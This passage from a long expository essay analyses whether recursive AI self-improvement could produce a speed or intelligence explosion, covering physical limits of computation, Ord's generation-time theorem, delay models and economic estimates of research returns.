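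After that point, more hardware allows more minds or larger ones, but not faster ones. This is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky's series than for Solomonoff's equations, which require only that each dollar buys more computing power, whether that power is used to speed up machine researchers or to add more of them. But Solomonoff also assumed that doubling the research community doubles its output, even though people who work at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to wait for one another's results. Yudkowsky observes that ten thousand researchers can't do in a year what a hundred can do in a hundred years.

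### The physical limits of computation

Engineers could start raising clock speeds again with new materials or a different kind of switch, but physical law would still limit the speeds they could reach.

No signal travels faster than light, which limits how fast a machine of a given size can run. Light covers 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so it travels only 10 centimetres during one cycle of a processor that runs at 3 billion cycles per second. A signal takes more than a thousandth of a second to cross a brain about 15 centimetres long through its fastest fibres, while light would cover the same distance in half a billionth of a second. If the parts of a machine that size had to exchange signals as often as the brain's do for each step of thought, the machine could run at most about two and a half million times as fast as the brain, though a smaller machine could run faster.

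Distance would also isolate fast minds from one another. Light needs about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway around the Earth. To a mind running a million times faster than a human one, that would seem like more than 18 hours, and a reply would take just as long. A research community that thought this fast would have to fit into a small space to hold a conversation.

Heat limits how compact a fast machine can be. The human brain uses about 20 watts. A machine that used the same energy per thought but thought a million times faster would need 20 megawatts, almost all of which would become heat. No cooling system could remove that much heat from something the size of a head. The designers would have to spread the machine out, which would lengthen the signal paths, or make each thought use much less energy.

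There is room for the second solution because existing chips use far more energy than they need to erase information. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Computers that avoided erasing information could in theory use even less, though nobody has built a practical one.

Quantum mechanics sets another limit, because the less energy a system has, the longer it needs to change from one distinguishable state to another. One joule allows at most about 6 × 10³³ such changes a second. Existing machines are so far below this limit that heat and signal delays will probably stop engineers long before they reach it.

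Infinite speed is impossible under these limits, but Chalmers considers it unlikely that human thought is anywhere near them. A millionfold speed-up needs only 20 doublings. The limits leave room for that many, but engineers may not find a way to achieve those doublings, and the doublings may not come ever more quickly.

### How a speed explosion would look from inside

Marcus Hutter pointed out in 2012 that members of an accelerating society might not experience an explosion. If everything in their world sped up at the same rate, the pace of progress would feel normal to them. In Yudkowsky's series, each doubling takes the designers two subjective years, so 20 doublings take 40 years of their lives. Infinitely many doublings would take them infinite subjective time, so they would never reach the singularity, even though it would happen on a definite date for people outside their society.

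The insiders could detect the acceleration by looking outside. Yudkowsky writes that they would see the planets slow down in the sky every time their chips improved. They would also find it increasingly tedious to talk to humans. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would wait what felt like almost four months for a person to ask a ten-second question.

Hutter thought that unaccelerated humans would miss the explosion too, because beyond some point they couldn't follow what the faster society was doing and so couldn't recognise its progress. They might see only that the machines used more power and sent new answers before anyone had finished reading the last ones.

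His argument about the insiders applies only if everything they depend on speeds up with them. If chips still took six months to make, the designers would notice the acceleration, because each new chip would seem to take twice as long to arrive as the one before.

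## How the two combine and when growth reaches infinity in finite time

Suppose machines design their own successors. Chalmers treats gains in intelligence and gains in speed as logically independent, so there are four possibilities: each new machine may be more intelligent than its designer, faster, both, or neither.

| | Each machine thinks as fast as the last | Each machine thinks twice as fast as the last |
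|---|---|---|
| Each machine is as intelligent as the last | Neither explosion | Speed explosion only |
| Each machine is 10% more intelligent than the last | Intelligence explosion only | Both |

Even with neither explosion, the world could change enormously, because people could copy machines of human-level ability. A million such machines, working as engineers without sleep, would design many things. Chalmers calls a rapid rise in the number of machine researchers a "population explosion" and finds this idea in Solomonoff's article too.

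An intelligence explosion could happen without a speed explosion if chips stopped getting faster, much as clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s, but each machine still designed a more intelligent one. If each design took two years, a hundredfold gain in intelligence could take longer than most human lives. With only a speed explosion, machines would eventually do centuries of engineering in a day, but they still couldn't solve a problem that no human engineer could ever solve.

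Chalmers can distinguish the two explosions only because he assumes that extra speed alone doesn't count as extra intelligence. Someone who measured intelligence by how much a mind gets done in a day would have to call every speed explosion an intelligence explosion. Even on Chalmers's assumption, each explosion would probably help the other in practice. More intelligent engineers would find ways to make faster chips, and faster engineers would reach the next gain in intelligence sooner.

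In AI research, each explosion may require the other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research with a fixed human staff and a fixed stock of computers, so that only the software improves. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. Efficiency roughly corresponds to speed, since more efficient software lets the same chips run AI researchers faster or run more of them.

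If AI can do half of the tasks, people still have to do the other half, which limits output. With Tadepalli's value for how well more work on one task makes up for less on another, even unlimited efficiency would raise output to only about six times what the people could produce alone. If AI can do every task but the computers supply only as much research labour as the staff do, output doubles and then stops rising, however capable the AI is. Progress in the model therefore keeps accelerating only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough.

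This doesn't contradict Chalmers, because his machines do all of the design work, while people in Tadepalli's model always keep some of it. Capability in the model is also only a rough counterpart of intelligence, because it is a share of tasks and can't rise above 100%. The model would treat a machine that did every task far better than any person as a more efficient one.

### Chalmers's combined example

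Chalmers puts both explosions into one example. Each machine needs two subjective years to produce a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. The generations therefore shorten as in Yudkowsky's series, from two calendar years to one and then to six months. After n generations, intelligence has multiplied by 1.1ⁿ and

4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years

have passed. Any number of generations fits into less than four years, and Chalmers writes that this process "would truly deserve the name 'singularity'".

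A hundredfold gain in intelligence takes 49 generations. The time they need depends entirely on what happens to the length of a generation.

| Length of a generation | Time for 49 generations |
|---|---|
| Always two years | 98 years |
| Two years at first, then half as long each time | Just under 4 years |
| The same, but one week of each cycle can't be shortened | About 4.9 years |
| The same, but six months of each cycle can't be shortened | 27.5 years |

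In the last row, the thinking takes a total of three years and the waiting takes 24 and a half years, as in the earlier example of a design cycle with fixed steps.

Greater intelligence doesn't shorten any generation in Chalmers's example. If speed stayed constant, intelligence would grow by about 5% a year and never become infinite. Speed would still become infinite in year 4 without any gain in intelligence. The speed explosion therefore determines when the singularity happens, and the intelligence explosion makes it a singularity in intelligence as well as speed.

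The 49th machine in this example would be about 560 trillion times as fast as the first, which physical limits may well rule out. But a lower speed limit would barely change the total time. If machines could never run more than about a million times as fast as the first, they would reach that limit after 20 generations. The remaining 29 generations would then take about a minute each, or half an hour in total. A six-month wait for a factory in each generation, however, would add more than 23 years. The length of an explosion therefore depends less on the ultimate speed of computers than on the steps that faster computers don't shorten.

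The example also assumes that each new generation takes two subjective years, however good the machines already are. If every generation needed twice as much thinking as the one before, the extra thinking would cancel the gain in speed, and the 49 generations would take 98 years again. If each needed 50% more thinking than the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into eight years. Chalmers's result can still hold if difficulty rises steadily, as long as speed rises faster.

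### The condition for infinite growth at a finite date

Toby Ord of Oxford University, the author of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published a general analysis of this boundary in August 2026. He begins with an equation common in economics,

dA/dt = kA^p

where A is some measure of a machine's ability and k is a constant. As in Moravec's equations, A becomes infinite at a finite date whenever p is above 1. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, give a latest possible date. If ability starts at A₀ and grows at least as fast as this equation requires, it becomes infinite no later than

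A₀^(1 − p) / (k(p − 1))

Moravec's dates are the case in which A₀ and k are both 1.

There is no particular reason why real progress should follow a power of A, so Ord replaces kA^p with any function f(A). A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times over every level from A₀ to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A)

If this total is finite, A becomes infinite at t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. f(A) must also stay positive as A grows, because ability stops rising wherever f(A) is zero. Jafari and colleagues use the same test, which goes back to the mathematician William Osgood.

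For powers of A, all growth that is faster than exponential satisfies the condition, but this isn't true of other functions. Ord's main exception is dA/dt = A log A, which is super-exponential but has no singularity. It is closely related to the earlier equation dx/dt = x(1 + ln x). The time needed to reach A grows like log(log A), which rises very slowly but has no upper limit. In the table, k is 1 per year and A starts at about 2.72, the number whose natural logarithm is 1.

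| dA/dt | Years to reach 100 | Years to reach 10^100 | Years to reach 10^1,000,000 | Years to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 | 229 | 2.3 million | Never |
| A log A | 1.5 | 5.4 | 14.7 | Never |
| A (log A)² | 0.78 | 0.996 | 0.9999996 | 1 |
| A² | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Within 15 years, growth in the second row produces a number with a million digits, yet it never reaches infinity.

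An equation like A log A could describe AI research if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity grew in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Ord later found that Kurzweil had proposed the same form in 2003, partly because Kurzweil couldn't see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. But Ord admits that this is a narrow case. If ideas became even slightly harder to find, growth would probably no longer take this form.

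The distinction between sustained acceleration and growth to infinity in finite time matters more for interpreting data. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. Someone who assumed a power law would conclude that the measure would reach infinity in finite time. If the pattern continued, it would multiply by about 310 in the first year and grow even faster in the second, but it would still be finite at every date. Tadepalli's model can't separate the two cases either, because it uses powers throughout, which makes the conditions for both identical. Ord's counterexamples show that this results from the choice of equations.

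Whether growth reaches infinity in finite time also depends on f(A) at every level of A up to infinity. Faster growth at higher levels can offset slow growth at lower ones, and fast growth may not continue. No one can therefore prove from a finite record whether a process will reach a singularity, although Ord still counts increasing returns as some evidence that it will.

### Why improvement in steps changes the result

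These equations treat improvement as continuous. In reality, an AI system helps developers build a new system, which can help with research only once it is built. Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone placed too near its loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, and the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are too short to matter for acoustics, but a step in AI development can last months or years.

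If A starts at 1 and grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², with time in years, it becomes infinite after one year. If the same gain, A², instead arrives only once a year, A is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42 and 1,806. It passes three million in year 5 and ten trillion in year 6, but it never becomes infinite, because only finitely many steps have happened by any date and each has added a finite amount. This is true for any rule that gives finite gains, however large, as long as every step takes a year.

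Ord therefore lets the length of the steps vary. He uses "generation time" for the time that one trip round the feedback loop takes, by analogy with generations in a growing population or a spreading disease. His theorem states that ability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period.
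- Ability rises above every finite level if the generations continue for ever.

Chalmers's combined example meets both conditions. Its generation times add up to four years, and 1.1ⁿ has no upper limit. It would still have a singularity in year 4 if each machine gained only a tenth of the first machine's intelligence (1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and so on). But if each percentage gain were 98% of the one before, as in the earlier table of diminishing returns, intelligence would rise more than a hundredfold within four years but stay finite.

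Generation time is the decisive factor because the condition on ability is easy to meet. Ability doesn't have to grow by a constant percentage, or even by a constant amount. A curve gets steeper when each step rises further or takes less time. A continuous equation combines these two effects, but when growth happens in separate steps, the curve can become vertical only if the time per step shrinks.

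Success on one condition also cannot make up for failure on the other, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. These times add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. In the second, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. These times add up to about 100.6 years, after which A is infinite.

The process without a singularity is nevertheless far more explosive for almost the whole century. If A starts at 1, it reaches 2,048 after three generations and a 620-digit number after four, which together take just over two years. In the other process, one year before A becomes infinite, it has gained only about 460 in total. People living through both histories would have much more reason to fear the one without a singularity, so the theorem is a poor guide to danger.

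Forecasters often track the doubling time of AI ability rather than the generation time, and Ord warns that this can mislead them. If ability goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000 and then to 100 million, with each step taking a year, the doubling time shrinks towards zero. But the generation time is always a year, so no singularity follows. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training of a model and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

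### What a floor on the generation time does

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can already rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But Ord expects this loop to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same. A better training method takes months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Faster research might shorten all of these loops considerably, but each might still take some minimum time.

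If the generation time settles at a minimum, ability can't reach infinity in finite time. Growth approaches an exponential if each generation improves ability by the same percentage, and a straight line if each generation adds the same amount. Growth can still be super-exponential if the percentage gain keeps rising, as in the example of yearly steps above.

Whether people could cope with exponential growth depends on the minimum time each improvement takes. Intelligence that grows 10% every six months doubles in about three and a half years, while 10% every week multiplies it more than a hundredfold in a year. Ord considers even a simple speed-up potentially dangerous. If AI only made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would arrive every year, even though the growth curve would keep the same shape.

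In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in July 2026, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, stressing "probably". His mathematics supports only part of that opinion. It gives a strong reason to doubt infinite growth, but the theorem doesn't determine how short a generation can become or how much each one adds, and the size of a finite explosion depends on both.

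### Delay and chance

In October 2026, Li and colleagues reached a result close to Ord's by adding a delay to a continuous equation. In their model, better software enlarges the research workforce only after a deployment time of D months. The workforce's capacity over the next D months therefore depends only on software that already exists. That capacity is finite, so progress over those months is finite too. The same reasoning applies to every later period of D months, so any fixed delay, however short, prevents software quality from becoming infinite in finite time.

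The growth that remains is still super-exponential if r, the ratio of the returns to research effort to the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is above 1. In one illustration, r is 1.386 and software starts out doubling about every 4.5 months. Without a delay, software quality becomes infinite in under 17 months. With a three-month delay, it never becomes infinite, but its logarithm eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A tenfold improvement would then become a hundredfold one after 6.4 months and a ten-thousandfold one after another 6.4.

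Li and colleagues also prove that no explosion occurs in a version where improvements arrive at random. Both proofs assume a delay before each improvement can help with research. They would not apply if some improvements could help immediately, or if the delay kept shrinking, which is the case Ord's theorem covers.

In a separate model without delays, Li and colleagues let improvements arrive at random, and more often as software gets better. An explosion still requires r to be above 1, but the model gives a range of possible dates instead of a single one.

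| Size of each improvement | Average time to infinity | Range that covers 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months |
| Twofold | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months |

A few large improvements don't average out the way many small ones do. Waiting for more data wouldn't narrow the range relative to the expected time left, either. With twofold improvements, the expected time left is always about 4.2 times the current doubling time, and the 90% range always runs from about 2.1 to 7.1 times that. Someone who needed twelve months to prepare a response and wanted a 95% chance of finishing in time would have to start while the doubling time was at least 5.6 months. The illustration starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which would already be too late.

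An observer might also recognise the acceleration late. Li and colleagues consider someone who sees every improvement arrive and knows how fast progress was at the start. This observer has to decide whether progress is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. If each improvement is 1%, the decision takes 130 improvements, or less than seven months on average, and about ten months remain. If each is a doubling, it takes nine improvements and about 17 months, which leaves less than two months. Real observers would have much poorer records.

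Uncertainty about r has an even larger effect, because an explosion can take extremely long when r is only just above 1. Li and colleagues use a range of estimates in which r is probably between 0.73 and 2.09. If r is above 1, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. Very long waits are common enough to make the average infinite, even though an explosion is certain in all of these cases. Li and colleagues stress that their numbers illustrate theorems and do not forecast AI development. Their model also leaves out the delays they show to be decisive, so its dates are best read as a reason not to rely on any single predicted date.

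### When the infinity comes from the measure

All of these results require a measure of ability, and a different measure can change them. In many recent models, A stands for the efficiency of AI software, which avoids the difficulty of measuring intelligence. Ord points out that these models describe a "labour explosion", in which a fixed amount of computing power does ever more work, rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards them as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

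Even when people agree on how to rank systems, they can assign different numbers to them, as Chalmers found with logarithmic scales. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for chess players. But an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's odds of beating a given opponent, and those odds have improved exponentially. Whether progress counts as super-exponential can therefore depend on the scale. Whether there is a singularity depends less on the scale, because when a quantity rises above every finite level, so does its logarithm.

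For some pairs of measures, one reaches infinity in finite time while the other stays finite. If a machine fails once an hour on average, and engineers reduce its failure rate linearly to zero over ten years, the average time between failures grows to infinity as the ten years end, while the failure rate stays finite throughout.

| Year | Failures per hour | Average hours between failures |
|---|---|---|
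| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | Infinite |

The right-hand column is the hyperbola 10/(10 − t), which has a singularity in year 10. The middle column only reaches zero, which would mean the machine had become perfectly reliable. Few machines ever do, but nothing infinite would happen to the machine if it did.

Ord compares this to a coordinate singularity in physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations for a black hole contain an infinity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from his choice of coordinates. The equations also contain an infinity at the centre, which no change of coordinates removes.

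METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a widely used measure of AI, the length of task that a system completes in 50% of attempts. Length here means the time the task takes a skilled person. If a system were equally likely to fail in every hour's worth of work, this length would be about 0.69 times its average time between failures, and halving the failure rate would double the length. An infinite length would then mean that the system never failed at the kind of tasks METR uses. The system might still be poor at learning from experience or at coming up with original ideas, and another system might solve harder problems with much less computing power.

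A forecaster who fitted a hyperbola to task lengths might therefore predict the date correctly and still be wrong about what it meant. Ord adds that such a measure has little connection with the generation time. A system that can work for longer without a mistake doesn't necessarily produce its successor any sooner, though it could if human corrections were holding up the work.

Jafari and colleagues define a singularity mainly as capability going to infinity, but their standard scale for capability rises as errors on a set of benchmarks fall towards an irreducible minimum, and is finite when they reach it. If that minimum is real, capability can't become infinite on this scale. The only possible singularity would then be the other kind they allow, in which capability stays finite but its rate of increase becomes infinite.

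### The phases of an explosion and its ceilings

Ord thinks an explosion, if it happened, might go through several phases. Ability grows exponentially at first because people do the research at a steady pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential. When the generation time can't fall much further, growth settles into a new, much faster exponential. Finally, ability approaches a ceiling, and the curve bends into an S-shape.

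In the version of Chalmers's example with six months of unavoidable waiting per generation, most of the gain in intelligence comes after the super-exponential phase. By the end of the tenth generation, eight years after the start, a generation takes barely more than six months and that phase is practically over, but intelligence has risen only 2.6-fold. The rest of the hundredfold gain comes during the steady exponential phase, which takes another 19 and a half years.

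The ceiling could be at any of several levels. The highest is the limit of intelligence, since even a perfect reasoner would need experiments. Matter and energy impose a lower one. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow. The best possible silicon chips may fall well short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural networks may fall well short of the best possible algorithm. Training data could also run short, particularly for skills that people have never put into words. The process could stall earlier still because of some weakness in the AI system that started it.

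Some of these ceilings might be temporary. Machines that had reached the limits of silicon could work on a replacement, but that loop takes years or decades, and growth would slow until they succeeded. Explosions that started from different systems could also stop at different levels. Ord therefore objects to the common assumption that an explosion would end only in a mind close to perfect rationality.

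## Whether AI research pays back enough to sustain itself

Each improvement in AI gives researchers more help in finding the next one, but the next one may be harder to find. Progress accelerates only if the help grows faster than the difficulty. Otherwise, the feedback loop can continue forever and still slow down. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is about the same balance in the design of intelligent machines, but he had hardly any data to test it. Economists had meanwhile been measuring this balance in human research, and people who study AI have borrowed their model.

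### The growth model and its threshold

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to describe technological progress in whole economies. For AI research, it becomes

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and L is the amount of research labour. δ (delta) is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.

λ (lambda) describes the effect of adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of one another's work.

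β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The percentage growth rate of A is δL^λ A^(−β), so if β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate once A has doubled. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows for any β above zero.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, C. If A measures how much research a unit of computing power can do, then L = CA. Substituting this into the first equation gives

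dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

The percentage growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ − β), so it rises with A if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually state the condition for a rising growth rate as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) uses a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. With the paper's values, growth at a constant rate would require about 1.65 times as much labour after each doubling of A. Each doubling provides twice as much labour, so growth speeds up.

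If λ were 0.62 instead, r would be about 0.61. A constant growth rate would then require 3.1 times as much labour after each doubling, but AI would still supply only twice as much. In the table, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use for recent software progress.

| Doublings of A | Total time if r is 1.39 | Total time if r is 1 | Total time if r is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
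| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 5 | 14 months | 22.5 months | 3.5 years |
| 9 | 17 months | 3.4 years | 12.6 years |
| 20 | 19 months | 7.5 years | 268 years |
| Infinitely many | 19 months | Never | Never |

Each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before if r is 1.39, and 131% as long if r is 0.61. In the last column, progress never stops, but after a few doublings it is slower than people would be used to.

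Chan and colleagues calculate that the growth rate would increase tenfold within about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Growth can't continue this way forever, because r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits. The projection in the table reaches infinity in 19 months. Li and colleagues get just under 17 months from the same λ and β because they treat 4.5 months as the doubling time at the initial speed.

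In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord uses r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both versions of r pass 1 when λ equals β, and with Chan and colleagues' values both are about 1.39 because β is close to 1. They can differ a lot when β is far from 1. If λ were 0.7 and β were 0.5, the ratio would be 1.4 but Ord's exponent would be 1.2.

### More researchers or more intelligent ones

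The feedback in this model comes from L = CA. If engineers halve the computing power that an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or the same number twice as fast, even if none of them becomes more intelligent. Solomonoff's 1985 equations contained a similar "population explosion", driven by cheaper hardware instead of better software. Ord calls the software version a "labour explosion".

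The initial population of automated researchers could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems with the skill of human experts will cost about as much to run as current systems, which have not reached that level across all of AI research.

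Large numbers of researchers probably could not make up for a lack of ability. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) remark in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Tadepalli points out that the standard model has an implication that is hard to believe, namely that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

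This objection could make an explosion either more or less likely. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace an outstanding one, a gain in ability could be worth far more than it is in the model. But Ho and Whitfill note that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r if A measured intelligence.

Another problem is that L = CA fits best when A measures how efficiently a finished AI system runs, while the existing estimates of r mostly measure how efficiently developers can train a system to a given level. More efficient training lets developers build a more capable system with the same chips, but it doesn't directly let them run more copies. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion anyway, which they call "potentially questionable".

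### How researchers have estimated r

If research labour and software quality both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of labour. For example, if quality quadruples every time labour doubles, it doubles twice for each doubling of labour, so r is 2.

Ho and Whitfill applied this idea to computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, and output by estimates of how quickly software had reduced the computing power needed for a given level of performance. They then fitted Jones's model to these data. Chan and colleagues averaged the central values across the three fields and got 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β.

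The table shows these and other estimates, most from a comparison by Tadepalli. They include Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's estimate for computer vision and one by Ege Erdil and colleagues for chess programs. Tadepalli also cites a range of 1 to 4 from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

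| Field | Estimate by | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Chess programs | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill's range for reinforcement learning, 0.38 to 2.71, is wide enough to fit almost any outcome.

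Paper counts are also a poor measure of the effort behind a discovery. For example, Ho and Whitfill note that today's language models use residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision research. Counting only language papers leaves out that research, but adding all vision papers would include many that have nothing to do with language. They suspect their estimates of r are too low because the omitted academic research probably grew more slowly than research at AI companies, so total effort rose less than they measured.

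Growth in computing power, by contrast, biases the estimates of r upward. Developers had far more computing power every year, and some of the progress attributed to researchers in the model may have depended on it. A software explosion would have to happen without that growth, and Chan and colleagues expect r to be lower when computing power is fixed or grows slowly. They also note that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and that including these would raise r.

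As a check, Ho and Whitfill tried a method that doesn't rely on papers. At OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff numbers about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in language models grew about threefold. They estimated that two-thirds of research spending went on computing. If computing is given that weight and labour the remaining third, r is about 0.96. The paper-based estimate for language models was about twice that, so the result depends heavily on how research input is measured.

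### Why lambda comes out above 1

A λ of 1.40 is strange because, taken literally, it means ten times as many researchers would make progress 25 times as fast. Economists usually assume that duplicated work keeps λ at or below 1, and both Ord and Tadepalli adopt this limit. Chan and colleagues describe λ as the returns to scale on research labour, set no upper limit on it, and don't explain why their value exceeds 1.

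The most likely explanation is that the data do little to constrain λ by itself. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress and assumed it was constant. If labour also grows steadily, a λ of 0.70 with a β of 0.505 fits just as well as a λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01, because the ratio of λ to β is the same. Tadepalli likewise notes that technology has no natural unit and that the data identify λ only jointly with the other exponents.

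Growth in computing power may also have inflated estimates of λ. Suppose progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power, and that computing power quadrupled each time labour doubled. Progress would then speed up by a factor of about 2.8 with each doubling of labour. Someone who counted only labour would conclude that λ was 1.5, even though the true exponent on labour was 0.5.

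If the only problem is that the data can't separate λ from β, the threshold is unaffected, but the speed of the explosion changes. With λ reduced to 1 and r still at 1.39, β would be about 0.72, and progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast, instead of 17. But if computing power inflated the estimate of λ, r is also too high, and the loop may not accelerate at all.

### Ideas that get harder to find

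In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared improvements in products such as computer chips and crops with the research effort behind them. To keep chip density doubling at the pace of Moore's law, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves about every 13 years.

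The 18-fold increase in research effort is only a little over four doublings. If chip density doubled every two years over the same period, it doubled about 21 times, which would make r about 5, far above the threshold. Research can therefore yield more than enough progress to sustain an accelerating loop even as ideas get much harder to find.

This value of 5 doesn't carry over directly to software. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and his co-authors measured research effort by spending, which includes equipment as well as people. In a software explosion only labour would increase, so r would be lower. The example shows only that a fall in research productivity can't tell us whether research sustains itself unless we compare it with the growth in output.

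David Thorstad relies on the same findings in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argues that predicting sustained, accelerating growth in machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. He expects growth to slow because ideas get harder to find, some part of the process becomes a bottleneck, and physical resources are limited. He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to increase it. In areas such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear improvements in performance.

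The model already includes the growing difficulty of finding ideas, as β, so someone who accepts Thorstad's evidence for it can still believe in an explosion if λ is larger than β. His argument about equal steps is harder to dismiss. If performance rises by one step each time software efficiency doubles, and r is 1.39, nine steps take 17 months, compared with more than three years at a constant pace. Progress would accelerate, but software that was 512 times as efficient would perform only nine ordinary steps better.

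Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is also reasonable. Estimates of r range from well below 1 to well above it, which makes an explosion plausible but far from established. An explosion also requires r to stay above 1 for long enough. If r fell below 1 after five doublings, the growth rate would peak at about four times its initial value and then decline.

### Experiments that need computing power

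AI researchers have to test their ideas, and most tests use a lot of computing power. A million new researchers with no extra chips might spend much of their time waiting for results. The equation L = CA leaves this out, because C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers, not the computing power they use for experiments.

Ho and Whitfill consider a formula in which research depends on both labour and computing power for experiments. A 1% increase in computing power raises the effective research effort by about 0.67%, and a 1% increase in labour raises it by about 0.33%. If only labour grows, the relevant value of r is therefore a third of the original. Their estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other estimates are also below 1.

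Even so, this formula has no upper limit, because more labour always helps a little. In another formula common in economics, extra labour eventually becomes useless. If K and L are computing power and labour relative to their present amounts, the effective research effort is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) describes how easily one input replaces the other. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so with K fixed at 1, F can't rise above 2^(−1/ρ).

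| ρ | Largest possible increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* finds that if ρ is −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30, so a year's progress would take about 12 days. That pace couldn't last on a fixed stock of chips, because ideas would keep getting harder to find and adding more researchers would no longer help.

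One reply is that a strongly negative ρ doesn't fit the history of AI. Computing power per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude, and if neither input could replace the other, a shortage of one should have nearly halted progress. This is a good argument against values such as −1, but it is less convincing if the scarce resource is experiments nearly as large as the largest models. Each of these experiments gets more expensive as the largest models grow, so the number a company can afford may have changed much less than its total computing power.

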